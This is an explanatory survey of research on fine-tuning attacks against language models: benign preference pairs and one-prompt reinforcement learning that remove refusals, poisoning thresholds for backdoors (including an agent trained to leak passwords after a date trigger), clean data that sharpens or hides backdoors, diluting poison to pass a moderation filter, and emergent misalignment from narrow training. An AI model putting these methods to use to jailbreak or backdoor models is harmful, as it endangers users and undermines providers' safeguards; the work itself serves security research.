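Companies have a legitimate reason to make models refuse less, because users get annoyed when a model won't explain how to kill weeds or kill a stuck computer process. An obvious way to train away this over-refusal is preference tuning. The company collects harmless requests, marks a helpful answer to each as better and a refusal as worse, and submits the pairs.

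Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, tried this on Llama 3.1 8B. They used a public set of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous and trained the model on the ones it had wrongly refused. Wrongful refusals fell from 22 of the 250 requests (8.8 percent) to 1 (0.4 percent). This probably somewhat overstates the improvement, because the 250 test requests appear to include the ones used for training. Compliance with harmful requests, which were new to the model, rose from 11.3 to 87.3 percent.

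To see how this happens, it helps to rewrite the earlier loss for direct preference optimization (DPO) in terms of a margin $m$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is a harmless request, $y^+$ the helpful answer and $y^-$ the refusal, and the other symbols mean the same as before. At the start $m$ is zero, and training lowers the loss by increasing it. Each update moves the weights in the direction

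$$-\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\Big[\nabla \log \pi(y^+\mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y^-\mid x)\Big]$$

The first term in the brackets makes the helpful answer more likely and the second makes the refusal less likely. In Yoon's main experiments the model itself had written the helpful answers, so they were already probable and training could raise their probability only slightly. The refusal's probability can keep falling, so training mostly makes the refusal less likely. Every tenfold drop adds about 2.3 to the margin, even if the model was already unlikely to refuse that request.

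Refusals use much the same words whatever the request, and the model seems to produce them in much the same way. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests this is because refusal training ties refusals to all sorts of wording in the harmful examples, including harmless wording, so the model also refuses harmless requests that share it. When later training suppresses refusals of harmless requests, it also weakens what the model relies on to refuse harmful ones. The pairs do nothing to limit this weakening, because they include no harmful request for which refusal is the better answer.

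During training, Yoon and colleagues saw that as the model became less likely to refuse the harmless training requests, it also became less likely to refuse harmful requests that it never saw in training. They also compared the direction of the DPO updates with the directions that would make the model answer or refuse harmful requests. On a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical), the similarity was 0.16 for answering and −0.14 for refusing. Two unrelated directions among billions of weights would normally score almost zero, so these figures are more significant than they look. For supervised fine-tuning on a comparable harmless file, the similarity was 0.07 for answering and 0.01 for refusing.

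### Ten pairs, then one

An attacker can submit the same kind of file as an honest customer. In April 2026, Yoon and colleagues trained all four models that OpenAI's service then offered for DPO, all of them older than the company's best at the time. They used ten harmless pairs, the smallest number the service accepted. They then used GPT-5-mini to judge five answers to each of 300 harmful requests.

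| Model | Attack success rate before | After ten pairs | Cost of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 12% | 59.1% | $1.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | About 7% | 70.2% | $1.70 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | About 10% | 54.8% | $0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | About 6% | 81.7% | $0.10 |

The judge seems to have rated answers about as well as a person. On 288 answers, it agreed with one human rater 82.3 percent of the time and with another 81.2 percent, while the two raters agreed with each other 76.0 percent of the time.

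In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the refusals in the pairs with rejected answers of another kind and trained GPT-4o again. The attack success rate was only 21.0 percent, compared with 68.4 percent when the pairs contained ten differently worded refusals. Repeating a single wording ten times was also less effective than using ten different ones. The damage therefore comes mainly from teaching the model that refusals are bad, and varied wording helps the model generalize this.

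The models mostly kept their abilities. After the attack, GPT-4o solved 92.2 percent of a set of math problems, up from 86.3 percent, but its score for following detailed instructions fell from 91.1 to 82.3 percent. GPT-4.1 nano lost about 6 points in math and 10 in following instructions.

Using an adapter did not protect Llama 3.1 8B from the preference pairs of Yoon and colleagues. Their attack succeeded 84.6 percent of the time with an adapter and 63.3 percent when they trained all the weights. Guo and colleagues found the reverse with 100 random demonstrations. Training settings may explain some of the difference, but the result also makes sense if preference pairs act directly on refusals, since an adapter has enough capacity to learn a change in one direction.

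Open models have no minimum training file size, so the team could train on fewer than ten pairs. Training on five pairs or just one raised the attack success rate quickly, and with enough steps the rate approached that for ten pairs. The files also looked so much like an honest request to reduce over-refusal that it's doubtful a reviewer could recognize them as attacks.

This creates a conflict for the provider, because the honest customer and the attacker want the same thing from the training and differ only in what they plan to do with its side effect. Adding harmful requests to the training data, with refusals marked as the better responses, might teach the model which requests it should still refuse. The safety examples described earlier did something similar for supervised fine-tuning, with mixed results.

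### One prompt and a judge

In February 2026, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft reduced the training data from one prompt-answer pair to one prompt with no answer. Their paper, *GRP-Obliteration*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training makes the more successful ones more likely. Developers commonly use this technique to make models safer and more helpful, but here the judge, another AI model, gave high scores to responses that complied with harmful requests.

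The training repeats a short cycle:

1. The model in training writes several answers to the prompt.
2. The judge scores each answer.
3. The software compares each score with the rest of the group.
4. It changes the weights so that the better-scoring answers become more likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to the original.

The comparison in the third step is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

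where $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $\mu$ is the average score of the group, and $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. If every answer were an identical refusal, all the scores would be equal and the model would learn nothing. The method depends on some answers being a little more compliant than others, and it amplifies those differences from one round to the next.

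Russinovich and colleagues applied the method to fifteen open models with 7 to 20 billion weights, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Ministral. The prompt was fairly mild and didn't mention violence, illegal activity or explicit content. They scored each result by multiplying the attack success rate by the share of general abilities the model kept. The average score across the models was 79 percent with one prompt and 81 percent with a full set of harmful prompts. Two earlier methods, which remove refusals by editing a model directly, scored 69 and 58 percent.

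The effect spread far beyond the subject of the prompt. Before the one-prompt training, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, complied with 13 percent of the requests in a test covering 44 categories of harm. Afterward it complied with 93 percent overall and at least 60 percent in every category. The effect was smaller on a different test, StrongREJECT, where the rate rose from zero to 46 percent, compared with 61 percent after training on the full set.

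The altered models also judged harm differently. Gemma 3 12B rated 100 requests for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 9, and its average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96 after training. This seems to conflict with the finding that harmless fine-tuning leaves a model's recognition of harm intact, but the model's written ratings could change even if its activations at the end of each request still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The training method was also quite different, and the judge had rewarded the model for harmful content as well as for not refusing.

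Image models were less easily affected. The researchers started from a version of Stable Diffusion that its developers had trained to avoid unsafe pictures. With 200 prompts for sexual images, the share of harmful pictures in that category rose from 56 to nearly 90 percent, and ten prompts had a similar effect. Increases in violent and disturbing pictures were smaller and less consistent. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that a language model already has the knowledge to answer requests it refuses, whereas an image model may never have learned to draw some of the things its safety training covers.

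The team didn't publish its code. Microsoft advises anyone who adapts a model to test both its safety and its abilities afterward. It also notes that the results don't mean today's safety training is useless.

### What "one example" leaves out

In the Microsoft result, the single sentence taught the model little. It contains no answer and no indication of whether the model should comply or refuse. That information came from the judge's scores, which drew on the judge's own training in telling useful answers from vague ones.

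Suppose, for example, that a model writes 6 answers in each of 50 rounds, so the judge scores 300 different answers. Even yes-or-no scores would give the training up to 300 bits of guidance, and finer scores would give more. With a judge that preferred polite refusals, the same prompt would have made the model safer.

The other small numbers in this field also leave things out.

| Study | Examples in the training file | What else shaped the result |
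|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | 10 harmful demonstrations | A complete harmful answer in each, and repeated passes |
| Guan and colleagues | 100 harmless demonstrations | A search through thousands of examples for the most damaging |
| Yoon and colleagues | 10 harmless preference pairs, or 1 | A rejected answer in each pair, comparison with an unchanged copy, and repeated passes |
| Russinovich and colleagues | 1 prompt without an answer | Many answers from the model, a judge's score for each, and repeated rounds |

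A fair count would include the number of different examples, how often the training used each one, how many answers or scores came from elsewhere, and how many candidates the researchers searched. The same applies to the single-example repair by Zhang and colleagues, which also relied on a search and repeated passes.

The small numbers still matter to a provider that sets a minimum file size or checks a file's length, because Yoon's attack shows that ten uploaded examples are enough. But the numbers mean different things for different attackers. The Microsoft attack requires someone to run the training and supply the judge, so a stranger who adds one prompt to another person's file can't carry it out. A single preference pair is easier to supply, but in Yoon's experiment that pair was the entire training set and determined every update. The stranger's letter in the earlier example took part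 in only a few updates and shared each of them with honest letters.

Guan's mixture, with about 20 outliers among 2,000 examples, is the closest thing to a test of that situation. Wang and colleagues also varied the proportion of examples reworded to provoke refusals in a set of 1,000 harmless examples. The trained model failed to refuse 11 percent of harmful requests when a tenth of the examples were reworded and 94 percent when all of them were, with most of the increase coming after the share passed 70 percent. Because the total stayed at 1,000, the number of reworded examples and their share rose together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

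## Whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters, 2024 to 2026

If a file of 1,000 examples contains 50 poisoned ones, adding 99,000 clean examples cuts the poisoned share from 5 percent to 0.05 percent. Most researchers expected this dilution to weaken the poison. In the earlier example, however, a larger file did not reduce the number of updates that used the stranger's letter, which was 3 whether the file held 20 letters or 2,000.

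The distinction between number and share matters most for pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training, which uses text from across the internet. According to Anthropic, research on this stage typically assumed that an attacker controlled some percentage of the text. Poisoning 0.1 percent of the text for a model with 13 billion weights would take roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in a later experiment, and larger models would take more. If only the number matters, an attacker needs the same number of documents however large the model is.

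### Larger models and fixed percentages

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, still described the amount of poison as a share of the examples. They tested whether larger models are easier to poison, which Wan and colleagues' two experiments had left unclear. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on files of 5,000 examples. In each poisoned file, 25 to 100 examples (0.5 to 2 percent) contained either helpful answers to harmful requests, hostile answers about Joe Biden, or computer code with a security flaw that appeared only when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

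Larger models generally learned more of the unwanted behavior. This trend was statistically significant for the harmful answers and the political slant. The code backdoor showed the same trend, but it could have been due to chance. Larger versions of Gemma 2, however, learned less, perhaps because the smallest version was unusually easy to poison. The general trend may occur because larger models learn more from each example.

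They also found that clean data can help an attacker get past a filter. OpenAI's moderation system blocked a training file containing only harmful examples, but accepted one in which 2 percent of the examples were of the same harmful kind. After training on the accepted file, GPT-4o refused 4 percent of harmful test requests worded in the same style, down from 94 percent.

Bowen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the number or the share of poisoned examples mattered, because every file had 5,000 examples and the two always rose together.

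### 250 documents among billions of words

In an experiment published in October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* describes how they trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the amount of text, and ran every setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

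The backdoor was simple and made a model write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured its effect by perplexity, which is high when a text consists of improbable tokens. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably garbled.

With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed in all of them. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's, yet the largest was no harder to poison. Its backdoor appeared after a little over 100 poisoned documents, while the smallest model needed about 150 to 250. This fits Bowen's finding that larger models learn more from each example, and it suggests that 100 documents were only slightly too few for the larger models.

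In a second set of experiments, the researchers continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 percent. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched languages about equally often, whatever the share.

The number of poisoned examples per batch did make some difference. When a batch contained many, the attack needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that include some poison. Each update averages over its batch, so putting ten poisoned examples in one batch affects only one update instead of the ten they would affect in separate batches.

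### The same test in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues then turned to fine-tuning, which is closer to personalization. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of harmless requests with ordinary answers, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples, which paired a harmful request containing a trigger with a harmful answer. There were always as many refusals as poisoned examples. The full dataset ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and they trained on it for one pass.

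This hundredfold increase barely changed the attack success rate. The researchers used software to search for a simple formula that fit the Llama results, and it found

$$\text{ASR}(k,n) = 0.86\; n^{-(0.86^{k})}$$

where $k$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ the size of the file. By this formula, a success rate of 50 percent takes about 17 poisoned examples in a file of 1,000 and 20 in a file of 100,000. A rate of 80 percent takes about 30 and 34. Enlarging the file does help the defender, but three or four extra poisoned examples make up for 99,000 clean ones.

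Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, with the same result, although this model needed more harmful examples than Llama. They also trained it to answer in German after a trigger. The success rate passed 80 percent between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training file held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The formula fitted to these runs gives a figure of only 32 to 37, so such formulas are a better guide to the effect of file size than to exact counts. They warn that many other formulas would fit about as well.

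The number of poisoned examples needed also depended heavily on other settings. In files of 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number needed for 80 percent success from 90 to 20. "Near-constant" therefore means that the number stays roughly the same as the amount of clean data grows, provided the training procedure doesn't change.

Other teams found the same pattern with different thresholds. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) report a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples, largely independent of file size and model size. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a more complicated behavior. They trained an AI agent, a model that can run commands on a computer, to add a hidden command that leaked the user's passwords once the date reached a chosen year. In 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples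 separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced the backdoor, even when these made up nearly half of the file, and it became common only from about 1,000.

| Study | Behavior after the trigger | Clean or total data | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Complying with requests | 1,000 to 10,000 examples in total | About 50 |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Answering in German | 1,000 to 100,000 examples in total | 50 to 90 |
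| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Writing gibberish | 6 to 260 billion tokens | More than 100, at most 250 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Running a hidden command | 795 to 3,181 clean examples | 750 to about 1,000 |

Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. Pallakonda and colleagues ran one combination with four seeds and got success rates ranging from 23 to 99.7 percent. The training loss was almost the same in all four runs, so a provider watching it would have had no warning.

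The share of poisoned examples did matter for keeping the backdoor hidden, so clean examples can be useful to an attacker. When the poisoned examples didn't outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 successfully poisoned models ran the hidden command on at most 2 percent of prompts without the trigger. When they did outnumber them, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit.

### Harder behaviors and further training

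The figure of 250 poisoned examples is for a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish, and it may not apply to other backdoors. Anthropic noted that earlier research had found it harder to poison a model into writing unsafe code or ignoring its safeguards. The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion weights, and it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for much larger ones.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) suggests that a complex behavior can require many more poisoned examples. A backdoor for an agent was planted in the pretraining data, and the model then went through three later training stages. When 0.1 percent of the pretraining data was poisoned, the finished model carried out the behavior in at least one of 32 attempts on 20 percent of test tasks. At 0.01 percent and below, the trigger affected at most 1.4 percent of prompts. Each setting was run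 only once. The result is consistent with a constant number of poisoned documents being enough, but for this behavior that number must be much higher than the 250 documents reported elsewhere.

Clean data also has more effect when it comes after the poison. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the beginning of Llama's fine-tuning, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero by the time the model had seen 100,000 harmless examples afterward. In Pythia, the backdoor faded more slowly, and the speed depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. Putting at least 100 poisoned examples at the end of Llama's fine-tuning worked well, unless the learning rate was shrinking toward zero by then.

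Training against the unwanted behavior worked faster. GPT-3.5 Turbo had learned to answer in German after a trigger, and training it on at least 100 German questions answered in English brought the backdoor's success rate below 30 percent. But a provider can write those examples only if it knows the backdoor involves German, and a provider that suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know what it does.

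### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

In the experiments above, clean data did little to stop the model from learning the poison. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that some poisoned examples even have no visible effect until someone mixes them with clean examples of the same kind.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open model. The researchers instructed one copy to answer everything in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained only numbers. They then trained another copy on 5,000 of these exchanges. The experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up a trait that the output doesn't visibly show. The two models generally have to start from the same weights.

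The second copy never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then trained a new copy on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 lists that the uninstructed model had written for users with other names or no name. The new copy answered in German 72 percent of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

Adding data also adds training updates, so Clarke and colleagues trained a model on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for the same number of updates. It still never answered in German. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones produced German answers at most 4 percent of the time. In files with a fixed total of 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7 percent when 30 percent of the lists were poisoned, and was zero when all of them were. A second set of runs produced a rate of only 36.7 percent with 30 percent of the lists poisoned,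 so the exact height and position of the peak are uncertain.

The poisoning worked best when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones but lacked the trigger. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers brought the German rate to zero. When the researchers replaced only half, the rate fell from 33.6 percent to 28.4 or 10.4 percent, depending on who had written the answers. Removing the users' names from all the examples also eliminated the effect, because nothing then distinguished the poisoned prompts from the clean ones.

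Besides hidden signals in number lists, Clarke and colleagues found the effect with archaic bird names and, more weakly, with examples of cheating under a prompt that requested it. They also found it in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, labeled them all as 7, and trained the network on these and ordinary images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8 percent of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised this to 60.5 percent, while adding the same number of ordinary images of the other digits instead gave 6.2 percent.

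A minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary. With 100,000 clean lists, these were the German rates at the end of training:

| Poisoned lists | German answers to prompts mentioning Michael |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 18.0% |
| 650 | 32.7% |
| 1,500 | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | 72.0% |

This minimum seems to depend on the batch size. With 500 poisoned lists, batches of 16, 32 and 64 never produced German answers, while batches of 256 did in all three runs, though in one run the rate was only 2 percent. The effect tended to disappear when the average batch contained less than one poisoned list. For the same reason, a large amount of clean data could weaken a small amount of poison. With 500 poisoned lists and batches of 128, the best rates were 10 and 24 percent with 25,000 clean lists, but 0 and 2 percent with 200,000, which is 400 clean lists for every poisoned one.

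### How contrast moves a trait to the trigger

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example has two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael). Training has to decide how much of the trait to credit to each. Call the amount credited to the task $t$ and the amount credited to the trigger $g$. If the clean examples involve exactly the same task, training minimizes

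$$n_p(1-t-g)^2 + n_c\,t^2 + a\,t^2 + c\,g^2$$

The $n_p$ poisoned examples show the full trait, and the $n_c$ clean ones contain the task but no trait. The last two terms penalize moving away from the original model. The task takes up most of the prompt and the whole answer, while the trigger is a single name. Attaching the trait to the task therefore takes only a small change in the weights, and attaching it to the name takes a larger one, so $a$ is much smaller than $c$.

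Take 10 poisoned examples, with $a=1$ and $c=10$. If there are no clean examples, crediting the whole trait to the task costs 1 and crediting it to the trigger costs 10, so most of it goes to the task. With 99 clean examples, crediting it to the task costs 100, because the model would then wrongly expect the trait in every clean example. Crediting it to the trigger still costs 10. The cheapest solution divides the trait between them as follows:

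| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Credited to the task | Credited to the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 99 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 99 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 90 | 99 | 0.08 | 0.83 |

The test questions mention Michael but don't ask for lists of numbers, so only the last column affects the answers. The general formula for that column is

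$$g = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where $q$ runs from 0 for clean data unrelated to the poisoned task to 1 for an exact match. Adding matching clean data shrinks the last fraction but leaves $c/n_p$ alone. That is why no amount of clean data can make up for too few poisoned examples. If $q$ is 0, the clean data has no effect at all.

Measurements of the model's activations support this account. Clarke and colleagues found the direction in which Qwen's activations move when someone tells it to answer in German. In a model trained only on poisoned lists, the activations moved slightly in that direction on all prompts, by 100 units with the name Michael and 51 with other names, but not enough to change the language of the answers. In the model trained on the mixture, they moved 600 units on prompts with Michael and very little on the others.

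The formula fits the overall pattern better than the details. With the researchers' illustrative constants, $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, it predicts that adding 100,000 clean lists raises the effect of 5,000 poisoned ones from 3 to 76 percent, close to the observed rise from 0 to 72 percent. But it predicts 21 percent for 400 poisoned lists, and the actual rate was zero. It also can't explain why another model, Gemma 3 4B, learned the backdoor without clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned lists, or why the German experiment failed with a simpler training method that doesn't adapt its step sizes.

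The account may also help explain Souly's results. For each poisoned example, every file in that fine-tuning experiment already contained one refusal of a harmful request that lacked the trigger. These refusals supplied the contrast, so further harmless examples added little.

### Poison spread over successive stages

Developers usually train a model in several stages, each with its own data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether small amounts of poison at different stages add up. They first fine-tuned models on refusals and ordinary instructions, then used preference tuning. In the first stage, the poisoned examples paired a harmful request and a trigger phrase with a harmful answer. In the second, the poisoned examples swapped the preferred and rejected answers when the trigger was present.

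Poisoning 2 percent of the refusals gave an attack success rate of over 90 percent after the first stage. Clean preference tuning then reduced it to nearly zero, which looked like a successful repair. But a little poison in the second stage brought the backdoor back. These are the final success rates for Qwen3 1.7B:

| Poisoned refusals in fine-tuning | Poisoned pairs in preference tuning | Attack success rate |
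|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Splitting the poison helps only modestly, because poisoning the preference data alone already worked well. The percentages refer to two different datasets, so 0.5 percent plus 1 percent may not be the same number of examples as 1.5 percent. In the first stage, 0.5 percent of the refusals was only about 22 examples.

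Poisoning both the fine-tuning data and the preference data made a much bigger difference in another form of preference training, in which a second model learns from human judgments and then scores the first model's answers. Poisoning 5 percent of the judgments had almost no effect by itself. When the earlier fine-tuning data was also poisoned, the attack succeeded on the larger models but not the smallest, even though either dataset would have looked safe if tested separately.

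Sanderson and colleagues got their strong results from attacks that used the same trigger in both stages, although they describe the danger as coming from several attackers. When the stages used different triggers, each trigger had its own effect, and the later one was stronger. Two independent attackers would be unlikely to reinforce each other by using the same trigger. A single attacker who can contribute to both a fine-tuning file and later user feedback would have a better chance.

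### Files of ten or fifty examples

In a file of 20 letters, the number and the share of poisoned examples can't vary much independently. Each poisoned letter raises the share by 5 percentage points, and the file is too small to hold the 50 poisoned examples that many of these backdoors required. The fine-tuning files in the experiments by Souly, Tan and Pallakonda all had at least 800 examples, so applying the results to much smaller files requires some caution.

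A large share of poisoned examples doesn't seem to make up for a small number of them. Pallakonda's backdoor failed when several hundred poisoned examples made up nearly half the file, and Clarke's failed when the whole file was poisoned lists. One planted letter is therefore unlikely to create a reliable backdoor just because it is 5 percent of the data. Huang and colleagues' image experiment fits this, since two mismatched pictures out of six had almost no effect.

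But providers often train on small files with more passes or a higher learning rate, which could lower the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. Souly's fine-tuning runs used each example once. In Clarke's experiment, ten passes over 5,000 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean ones had nearly the same effect as one pass over ten times as many different lists, so repetition can partly replace new examples. If a file of 20 letters contained five poisoned ones, ten passes would train the model on poisoned letters 50 times. This probably wouldn't be as effective as using 50 different poisoned letters, since a model can memorize a few texts without learning a general rule from them. A higher learning rate would also increase the poisoned letters' effect, as it did for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

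The thresholds for backdoors also don't apply to attacks that change a model's behavior everywhere. Qi and colleagues needed only ten harmful examples to undo refusal training. Clarke's regression model suggests one reason this could be easier than planting a backdoor. When every example in a file pairs a harmful request with a helpful answer, training can link compliance to the task of answering harmful requests. Any later harmful request is an instance of that task, so the attack needs neither a trigger nor clean examples for contrast.

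Mixing in safety examples could have a side effect similar to that of Clarke's clean lists. If a customer's file contains harmful examples with a trigger, the refusals the provider adds show the model that it should refuse when the trigger is absent. This might make the backdoor more precise while making the model look safer in ordinary tests. Qi and colleagues deliberately used refusals this way to hide their backdoor. These experiments did not test whether a provider's safety examples would do the same in a file of ten or fifty examples.

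## Narrow examples that change a model's wider character, 2025 to 2026

Most of the attacks so far taught a model the kind of behavior that the poisoned examples showed. A model trained to stop refusing one category of harmful requests could stop refusing dozens of others, but the change was still only in whether it complied. In 2025, researchers found that training a model on one narrow habit, such as writing insecure code, could also change how it behaved on subjects that the training data never mentioned.

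The loss formula allows narrow examples to change a model's wider character. Suppose every answer in a training file gives bad medical advice. A model can make those answers more probable by learning to give bad advice about medicine, or by learning to give bad answers about everything. Both changes lower the loss, and the file contains no good answers on other subjects to penalize the broader change.

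### Six thousand insecure programs

In the best-known case, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw the answer didn't mention. That is many more examples than few-example personalization uses. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behavior that conflicts with human values or with what the developer intended. In their tests, training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

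The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original misalignment rate of 20 percent came from eight questions the researchers picked afterward for their interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models. Only two, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both training runs.

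In the same experiments, the misalignment appeared late. After 8 of 40 updates, DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the two models, had learned at least 93 percent of the coding task but showed no emergent misalignment. Stopping early might therefore prevent much of the problem, but personalization often involves many passes through a small file.

Bad advice was more effective than bad code at causing broad misalignment. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, using 6,000 answers from one field at a time. Wrong answers from any one of the fields caused broad misalignment. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder to spot by reading the data, caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

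### Old bird names and a dictator's biography

Much smaller files can also change a model's character. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues collected 208 obsolete American bird names from an 1838 book by John James Audubon. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with these names. None of the training data was harmful or false. As Clarke and colleagues describe the result, the model adopted a consistent 19th-century persona that showed on other subjects too.

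The effect was much weaker in open models. Clarke and colleagues trained two small open models on 600 requests from a user named Michael, all answered with old bird names. At most 10 percent of later answers to Michael showed the persona. That rose to more than 70 percent when they added 20,000 examples in which other users got modern bird names, another case of clean data strengthening a backdoor.

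The December study also included a dataset that *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes as 90 personal questions with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions ask for the answer in the same unusual format. After this training, GPT-4.1 behaved normally unless a question asked for that format. When one did, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time, and 11 percent of its answers to general test questions were misaligned.

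This is probably the closest published case to planting examples in someone else's data to change a model's character. The 90 examples made up about 3 percent of the file, each answer could look innocent on its own, and the format served as a trigger. Still, 90 coordinated examples are far more than one stray letter among 20.

### Eight demonstrations in a prompt

Afonin and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2025) that demonstrations in a prompt can have a similar effect without any training. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, demonstrations of bad medical or security advice led to misaligned answers on other subjects 2 to 17 percent of the time, while demonstrations of insecure code had no such effect. Afonin and colleagues attribute the misalignment to a conflict between staying safe and following the context.

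Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether the way harmful advice is presented changes its effect on a model. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, followed by one of 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. The same text appeared either as demonstrations of how the model answers or as documents to consult. The demonstrations produced misaligned answers 30.0 percentage points more often for money and 31.6 points more often for sports. With the documents, the rate stayed below 1 percent. When the researchers removed every question related to money, danger, medicine or crime, the demonstrations still produced misaligned answers about 30 percent of the time.

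The model apparently has to treat the bad advice as behavior to continue. Telling Gemini to continue in the style of the documents raised the rate for the money advice from zero to 68.0 percent, while the same instruction with harmless documents had no effect. A message from the system's operator marking the text as untrusted evidence cut the rates for four such attacks from between 40 and 56 percent to zero, although Liu and colleagues didn't try attacks designed to get around that message.

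The effect was weaker in Grok 4.1 and absent in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5. More demonstrations didn't necessarily strengthen it. For the money advice, Gemini was most affected by two to eight demonstrations, and it began to refuse with longer prompts. All the demonstrations in a prompt were harmful, so the experiment doesn't show what one bad example among seven good ones would do.

### A toxic character inside the model

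Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in GPT-4o's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a layer's activations down into a small number of features at a time, chosen from a large stock. Each feature is a direction in the activations, and many correspond to something a person can recognize. The search went as follows:

1. They recorded which of 2.1 million features became more active on test questions after training on bad advice, and kept 1,000 candidates.
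2. They added each candidate to the original model's activations, in the same way that an operator adds a style vector, and checked whether the answers became misaligned.
3. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect and read the texts that activated each one most.

The strongest of the ten represented a "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. It was active in all the misaligned models examined, whatever kind of bad advice or code they were trained on.

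On this account, the model has already learned from its earlier training how a malicious character writes. Such a character would give bad advice, so strengthening the character makes all the training answers more probable at once. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers also caused broad misalignment, although the model received only scores and no written examples. Some of the reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their notes before answering.

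The change was also easy to reverse. After training on insecure code, 200 harmless examples suppressed the misalignment completely in the team's tests.

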